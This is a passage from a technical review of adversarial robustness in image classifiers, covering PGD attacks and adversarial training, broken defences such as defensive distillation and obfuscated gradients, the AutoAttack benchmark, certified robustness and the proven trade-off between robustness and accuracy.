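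Restarting the attack finds more errors even though the losses from different runs are close together. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, a single run of 40 steps left 93.2% of the test digits correctly classified, while 20 random restarts left 90.4%. So for about 280 of the 10,000 digits, the first run failed and one of the others succeeded. When an image is near the decision boundary, a small difference in loss decides whether the network misclassifies it. Stronger attacks later found more errors, though not many on MNIST. By 2021, submissions to the public *mnist challenge* (2017) had lowered a similar network's accuracy from 89.6% to 88.0%.

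Proofs about the inner problem exist only for much simpler settings. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD converges for two-layer networks, after changing the loss that the attack maximises. Their result for the whole of training also assumes that the data are linearly separable. For deep networks, researchers still rely on experience. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts adversarial training among the most effective robustness methods, and its supplement describes the perturbation that PGD finds as "believed sufficiently close to the optimal attack".

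Even if PGD always found the point with the highest cross-entropy loss, it could fail to cause a misclassification, because the classifier may still label that point correctly. In an example from Cevher's lectures, a classifier chooses among four classes, and the correct one is "dog". At one point in the ball, it gives dog 49% and cat 51%, so it predicts "cat", and the loss is 0.71. At another point, it gives dog 26% and the other three classes 24%, 25% and 25%. The loss there is 1.35, so an attack that maximises the loss would choose this point over the first, but the classifier still predicts "dog".

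*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) treats this as a fundamental flaw of the min-max formulation. Minimising cross-entropy makes sense in training because it is an upper bound on the number of errors (up to a constant factor), so lowering it limits the errors. But the attacker maximises cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound need not increase the number of errors. The attacker should instead maximise the margin, the amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's.

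The argument for a margin loss is sound, but the practical difference seems modest. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a margin loss taken from Carlini and Wagner. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps of this attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, so cross-entropy gave a slightly stronger attack. Cevher's lecture also compares the two losses for training. At the best point in training, a CIFAR-10 network trained on ten-step margin attacks had 45.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and one trained on ten-step PGD had 45.9%. On clean images, the margin-trained network had 85.4% accuracy and the PGD-trained network had 83.7%.

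### Training needs a larger network

Even solving the min-max problem perfectly could leave the worst-case loss high, if no setting of the network's weights can make it low. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. A straight line may separate two classes of points but cut through some of the squares drawn around them. The boundary has to bend to keep every square on its correct side. A robust classifier therefore needs more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated boundaries, than one that is only accurate.

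They tested this on MNIST, starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. The first network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture), followed by a layer of 64 units. Small networks classified digits well after standard training, but after PGD training at a radius of 0.3 they gave the same answer for every picture.

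This collapse to a constant prediction is a reasonable solution to the min-max problem. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% for every image has a loss of 2.30 everywhere, and no perturbation can raise it. If a small network cannot separate the balls around images of different digits, predictions that vary with the image may have such high losses at some points in the balls that the average worst-case loss exceeds the constant prediction's 2.30. Larger networks did not collapse, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as their size grew.

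For CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers. A residual network is a standard design in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it. The table gives accuracy on the full test set, with attacks at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
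| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training failed completely at this radius. PGD, which takes several steps, fooled both FGSM-trained networks on every test picture, while the networks with standard training still classified a few per cent correctly. FGSM training also lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM pictures than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking. A small random move before the FGSM step had exposed the weakness of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network, but it did not do so here, and the wide network still scored 95.0%.

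Widening the network reduced the loss in clean accuracy from PGD training more than it improved robust accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points compared with standard training in the narrow network, and by 7.9 points in the wide one. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore came from networks that were too small, but it is unclear how much would remain in a large enough network. The result is also consistent with what Kurakin and colleagues suspected, that their ImageNet network had lacked the capacity for iterative training, but cannot confirm it.

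PGD training also made attacks transfer less well between networks, because it made the networks' gradients less similar. Mądry and colleagues independently trained two copies of a wide network and tested one on PGD examples computed on the other. Its accuracy on these examples was 0.0% when both copies had standard training and 64.2% when both had PGD training.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared

The MNIST results were very good. The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. Standard training gave it 99.2% accuracy on clean digits, but only 6.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.3. After PGD training it scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Training with this stronger attack and larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues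 had seen a small gain on MNIST from FGSM training at 0.25.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images much more on CIFAR-10. The wide network's error rate rose from about one in 21 to one in eight, and an attacker could still change its answer on nearly half of the images it classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and hoped larger networks would improve it. Later networks have scored far higher on robustness.

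Part of the reason MNIST is so much easier became visible when they looked inside the trained network. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter doesn't detect any pattern. It multiplies each pixel by a constant a, subtracts a constant b and replaces negative results with zero:

ReLU(ax − b)

This sets every pixel value below b/a to exactly zero. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either background or ink, so an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise the background only to about 0.3 and lower the ink only to about 0.7. A threshold between those values removes the perturbation from the background and still lets the ink through. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such gap between two kinds of pixel, so thresholding doesn't help there.

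Mądry and colleagues tried building the thresholds and some other features of the trained network into networks by hand, instead of using adversarial training. PGD fooled these networks on every test image. The thresholds evidently help only in combination with the rest of what the trained network learned.

### Testing at other radii

All these figures come from tests at the training radius. When Mądry and colleagues tested the same networks at smaller radii, accuracy was equal or higher, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. At a radius of zero, the test measures clean accuracy. A network trained at 8/255 therefore has some protection at 4/255 as well, but training on the larger ball lowered its clean accuracy.

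The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded the training radius of 0.3. Thresholds would produce such a drop, since they completely suppress background changes up to some size and let larger ones through. A network trained for one radius may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who uses a slightly larger one, and the min-max formula does not reward it for losing accuracy gradually beyond the training radius.

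They also attacked the networks with perturbations bounded in l2 length. The MNIST network stayed fairly accurate under PGD up to a length of 4.5, at which some of the altered digits could confuse a person. This robustness is less certain than the l-infinity result. An l2 attacker can change a few pixels by enough to cross a threshold, but the filter's gradient is exactly zero for pixels below the threshold, so PGD cannot use it to find these larger changes. An attack that does not depend on gradients might do better.

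## From 2018: Failed defences and a standard test of robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that earlier ones missed. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, and readers cannot tell this from the score alone. From 2016 onwards, researchers re-tested dozens of published defences with stronger attacks. Nearly all scored lower than their inventors had reported, and some scored zero.

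### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a promising early defence. It trains two networks of the same size. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, also at temperature T. After training, the second network runs with T set to 1. The method's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

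Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they explained what had gone wrong. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

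Large logits matter because of the form of the cross-entropy gradient. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability, then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ (summed over the wrong classes)

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability that the network gives to a wrong class. If the logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct, the wrong classes have a total probability of 13%. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces that to about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores zero, the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the multiplication doesn't change which logit is largest, so every adversarial example still exists.

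Dividing the logits by T before computing the loss was enough to make L-BFGS work again. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks avoid the softmax altogether. To make the network answer with a target class t, they minimise

max(largest zᵢ over i ≠ t, minus z_t; −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack only requires the target class to have the largest logit, while a larger κ requires that logit to lead by κ. These attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested. For a random target class on MNIST, the average l-infinity distance to the adversarial example was 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without it. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, and their success rate reached 100% at κ = 40. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by T, a result that remained unexplained.

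### Misleading gradients

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were of little use to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. These seven defences masked their gradients by design, unlike the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues had studied a year earlier, which learned to do so during training.

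Defences can make gradients unreliable in several ways. Some process the image with an operation such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or undefined. Others alter the image at random, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. A defence may also pass the image through a very long chain of computations, which can make the gradient extremely small or large.

An attacker can get around all of these. For rounding, the attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding were a similar smooth function. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. One defence resized and padded pictures at random, and its inventors had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of the choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

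Thermometer encoding, another of the seven, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in colour usually leave the string unchanged, so the gradient is of no use to an attacker. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. An attack that replaced the steps with a smooth ramp reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The combined defence had been trained with a weak attack, which did not produce the examples that the stronger attack found.

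Two of the nine defences did not rely on misleading gradients. One was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the re-test could not bring its accuracy below the level claimed. The other was a variant trained partly on examples from an earlier network. Its claimed robustness was much lower, and it had 15% accuracy at about half the radius.

### AutoAttack

Researchers were still choosing and tuning their own attacks in 2020, which made their results hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Each attack runs only on the images for which the previous attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

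Auto-PGD, or APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, so that it can explore widely. At checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and searches more finely there. Each move also includes a share of the previous one, called momentum:

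x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75(z_{k+1} − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

Here z_{k+1} is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, and Π is again the projection.

AutoAttack first runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which is vulnerable to the same problem of large logits as before. It then runs APGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest zᵢ over i ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

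where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, so the loss is positive only when the network errs. The denominator removes the effect of scale. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a DLR of −0.5 if the first class is correct, and so do logits of 400, 200 and 0. The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner has no such denominator, so a defence could still disturb it by rescaling its logits.

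AutoAttack uses a version of DLR that aims at a particular wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Without the fourth logit, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and the target class had the third-largest. APGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

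The new loss contributed more than the automatic step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, instead of the one with the highest loss within a fixed ball. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε. Square Attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and judges them by the network's output scores.

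The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al., and the others come from papers by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al. The radius is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
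| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, and the three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same result on it. On the other networks, at least one attack failed badly. APGD on cross-entropy left Pang and colleagues' network with 89.48% accuracy, though its robust accuracy was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' network.

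AutoAttack measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. On the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that of an attack that needed much more computation. The most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training, but several defences that had been presented as the most robust to date were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' network. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack was usually the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks. This would make sense if other MNIST networks also learn thresholds that block gradients, as Mądry and colleagues' network does.

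### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and Croce and colleagues restrict entry to networks on which they expect that test to work. An eligible network must meet three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the picture must not be zero in general. Otherwise the test would need gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or a smooth substitute that someone has to design for each defence.
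- It must give the same output every time for the same picture. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also blurs the meaning of robust accuracy, since the network may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing a gradient through such a loop is difficult or very expensive. This excludes many defences that adapt to each picture at test time, an approach that researchers later tried with CLIP.

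Entrants must also have a public paper and share the network's weights with the organisers, who run the test themselves. The organisers accept temporary entries without weights but mark them as unverified. If another attack gives a lower figure than AutoAttack, the ranking shows that figure in a separate column.

Croce and colleagues set these conditions because they preferred excluding some defences to publishing inflated scores. They acknowledge that the conditions may bias the ranking and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded defences.

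The conditions do not cover every case. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can switch many units on or off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the points nearby. AutoAttack reduced the network's reported accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, but running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should add little if the gradients are useful.

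### Why a fixed test is not enough

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still overcame all thirteen published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose the defences to cover a range of ideas, not according to whether the attacks succeeded.

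The original evaluations often reused an attack that had defeated some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were simpler. Most were close to plain gradient descent with a better loss, aimed at the one or two components that mattered. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They claim that the evidence for the defences was too weak, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

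A later case supports them. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and classifies them using several layers of one network. It then combines the scores with a sorting rule, CrossMax. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced patterns resembling the target class, which often happens with robust networks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with perturbations of up to 8/255.

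| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a margin loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and an attack using APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

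The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack, so CrossMax had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find instead of preventing them. None of the techniques was new. Because the defence is random, RobustBench's rules would have excluded it, and its AutoAttack score was never good evidence of robustness.

Fort also found an error in the original re-test. An earlier version of the attack ran in stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output, which let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the altered images stay within the permitted limit, so Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

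AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some defences that do use adversarial training. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) tests networks with extra "dummy" classes, to which attacked images can be assigned without counting as errors. One such CIFAR-10 network has 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but about 32% under an attack that pushes the image away from both the true class and the dummy class.

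For ordinary adversarial training, the standard test seems close to the best anyone can do. Croce and colleagues report that the two strongest known attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) trains networks with a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed. So an AutoAttack score is fairly reliable for a plain adversarially trained network, but if the defence adds unusual components, the score needs support from an adaptive attack.

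### Checks on a table of results

A reader can catch many bad evaluations without running any code by checking whether robust accuracy falls to zero as the radius grows. At a radius of 1, the attacker may replace the picture with any other, so any network that gives more than one answer should fail on every image. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing.

Accuracy should change little when the attack takes more steps. If going from 20 steps to 100 still lowers it considerably, the attack has not converged and the true accuracy is lower. But a stable figure is weak evidence by itself, for two reasons. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off below the highest loss it could reach, and when the gradient is zero, as with distillation, adding steps does not help.

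Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, because the perturbation ball includes the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks had measured robust accuracy above their clean accuracy. The condition "on the same images" matters because some papers attack only a sample of the test set, or only the images that the network classified correctly.

Results are also suspicious if a weaker attacker does better than a stronger one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several such signs, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. In the thermometer-encoding paper, for example, the adversarially trained network had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, although the white-box attacker could have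 used the same images. Results that pass all these checks may still come from a weak attack.

### Tested and certified robustness

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true value. It is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the ball contains no adversarial example, so accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein give a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack score of 93.96%, so the true figure lies between them. On CIFAR-10, networks that allow such proofs are much less accurate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a method with 62.7% certified and 79.8% clean accuracy at 2/255, but the best certified figure in its table at 8/255 is 35.3%. Two methods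 reach that figure, and the more accurate of them has 52.0% clean accuracy. That network's accuracy under an attack was 35.7%, so the proof misses almost no robust images and the low score is due to the network itself. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, but no guarantee. The 35.3% may not be the record, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) regards networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change as the best at 8/255. Randomised smoothing, which takes a network's most common prediction over many noisy copies of an image, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports 71.8% for it at 2/255, although *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the smoothing methods it compared did worse than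 exact proofs at both radii.

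## 2018–2019: The trade-off measured and proved in simple models

By 2018, re-testing had confirmed most of the robustness of PGD-trained networks, so researchers could begin to measure how much clean accuracy was lost in gaining it. They could not rely on the earlier ImageNet figures for this, because those came from networks that still failed against iterative attacks.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network at several perturbation radii and measured their accuracy on clean and adversarially perturbed images. After standard training, clean accuracy was 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results of adversarial training and of a mixed version that left half of each batch unaltered. Each attack uses the same radius as the training.

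| Pictures and radius | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, mixed training | Attacked, standard training | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 99.43% | 29.45% | 95.05% | 95.29% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.99% | 99.22% | 0.05% | 92.86% | 90.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 99.17% | 0.00% | 89.92% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 0.99% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
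| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 0.08% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 0.00% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

Adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy more at each larger radius, and the drop reached 12.6 points at 8/255. On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, and training at 0.3 lowered it by 1.9 points.

Tsipras and colleagues used the mixed batches to test whether a network loses accuracy simply because it never trains on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mixing recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points lost but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points. On MNIST at 0.3, it recovered nearly the whole loss and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points, so most of the drop there was avoidable. The size of the CIFAR-10 loss also depended on the network. Tsipras and colleagues used a small one, and Mądry and colleagues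 had already found that a wider one loses much less accuracy.

When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of the data, however, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. The gain shrank as they added pictures and became a loss on the full datasets. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' view of adversarial training as a regulariser. With more data there is less overfitting to prevent, and the perturbations start to remove patterns that would have helped. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced ImageNet with broad classes such as dog and bird than on MNIST, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for photographs than for digits.

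### Comparing networks with standard training

Su, Zhang and colleagues also reported a trade-off in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), but they did not train any network to be robust. They attacked 18 existing ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), each on up to 1,000 pictures that it classified correctly. They used an iterative attack to search for the smallest l-infinity change that would make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a radius.

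AlexNet, with 56.9% clean accuracy, needed the largest changes. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, was among the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

smallest change = 0.062 + 0.029 ln(1 − accuracy)

It gives about 9.6/255 for AlexNet and 2.8/255 for NASNet. Each halving of the error rate lowers this value by about 0.02, or 5/255. The trend also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

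The formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other network was both more accurate and more robust. By definition, greater accuracy on the frontier always comes with less robustness, so the fitted line was bound to slope downwards. The pattern is less consistent off the frontier. A small MobileNet had only 59.1% accuracy and was still one of the most vulnerable networks. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly harder to fool in l-infinity distance and usually more accurate too. The line also reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, so it cannot hold for much more accurate networks.

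Tsipras and colleagues kept the network and the data the same and changed only the training, so the fall in clean accuracy is an effect of the training. Su and colleagues instead compared 18 ImageNet networks that differ in architecture, size and much else. Iterative attacks succeeded on nearly every picture for all of them, which showed that five years of progress in accuracy had not brought robustness. The comparison does not measure how much accuracy AlexNet or NASNet would lose in adversarial training.

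### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they could prove a trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 1 features, numbers that play the part of pixel values:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + noise, with independent normal noise of variance 1

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. One that uses only the sign of x₂ is right 51.2% of the time.

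Averaging the weak features makes them very useful. The average still has mean ηy, but its variance is 1/d instead of 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. It has the correct sign with probability

Φ(η√d)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. When η is at least 3/√d, as it is here, this is at least Φ(3), or 99.87%. So a classifier that ignores x₁ and averages everything else is almost perfect on clean inputs.

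An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 in the example, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature and move its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then almost always has the wrong sign, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. Each shift is small compared with the noise in a single feature, but averaging reduces the noise and not the shift. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of at least 1.

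### Why no other classifier escapes

A cleverer classifier might combine the features in some way that survives the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can do so and stay very accurate. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a radius of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

The proof considers an attacker who leaves x₁ unchanged and subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature. This gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −y. So in any input, attacked or not, x₁ and the weak features point either to the same class or to opposite classes. Let A be the probability that the classifier predicts the other class when they agree, and B the probability that it follows x₁ when they disagree.

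On clean inputs the weak features always point to the true class. With probability p, x₁ agrees with them, and the classifier errs if it answers against both. Otherwise x₁ is wrong, and the classifier errs if it follows x₁. This gives

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is right and disagrees with them, so the classifier has to follow x₁ to be correct. Otherwise everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it answers against both:

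accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A

The first line means that B is at most (δ − pA)/(1 − p). Putting this into the second line gives

accuracy under attack ≤ δp/(1 − p) − A(2p − 1)/(1 − p)

Since p is at least one half, the last term can only lower the bound, and the theorem follows.

The trade-off arises when x₁ and the weak features disagree. On clean inputs x₁ is then wrong, but under attack it is usually right. Nothing in the input shows whether it has been altered, so the classifier must apply the same rule in both cases. When p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of the disagreements, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has clean and robust accuracy of 95%, exactly what the bound allows.

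The proof applies to any classifier, regardless of how it works or how many examples it trained on. Even the most accurate classifier possible, built with full knowledge of the distribution, is fragile here. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers all classifiers. The paper also proves that flexible robust classifiers keep their boundary near the most accurate one when the radius is small. That result assumes continuous distributions, so it does not apply here, where x₁ has only two possible values.

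### Training in the artificial problem

A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is about the classifier that training finds. It covers a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives it over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy at a radius of 2η. Adversarial training gives it a clean accuracy of p, and the same robust accuracy at any radius below 1.

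In a linear classifier, a weight of size w on a weak feature adds ηw, on average, to the score for the correct class. The worst-case attack subtracts εw, which is at least 2ηw. The weight therefore lowers the average score under attack, so adversarial training sets it to zero and the classifier uses only x₁.

A reasonably accurate and robust classifier exists for this problem, but ordinary training does not produce it because its clean accuracy is lower. The model may also help to explain transfer attacks, because every accurate classifier for this problem has to rely on the same weak features, so the same shift will fool them all.

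Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Roughly, a pixel helps such a classifier against an attacker of radius ε only if its correlation with the label, measured as |E[yxᵢ]|, is at least ε. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, and some of those correlations may have been due to chance in the training set. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. On the training digits, adversarial training at a radius of 0.2 lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from about 14% to 76%. The test figures are harder to trust, because the adversarially trained classifier's reported accuracy is higher under attack (74.65%) than on clean digits (70.05%), which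 is impossible if both figures come from the same digits.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Classifiers that used few pixels were more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts. This is direct evidence that weakly correlated features cause the trade-off, though only for a linear classifier and two digits.

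### From the model to photographs

In the model, a classifier that uses only x₁ has an accuracy of p on both clean and adversarial inputs, so robustness never requires giving up more than 1 − p of clean accuracy. If the robust features of a dataset together identified the class 99.9% of the time, the necessary loss would be at most 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows this figure for CIFAR-10, but people easily recognise its images after changes of 8/255, which suggests that it is high. If so, the theorem alone cannot account for a loss of 12.6 points.

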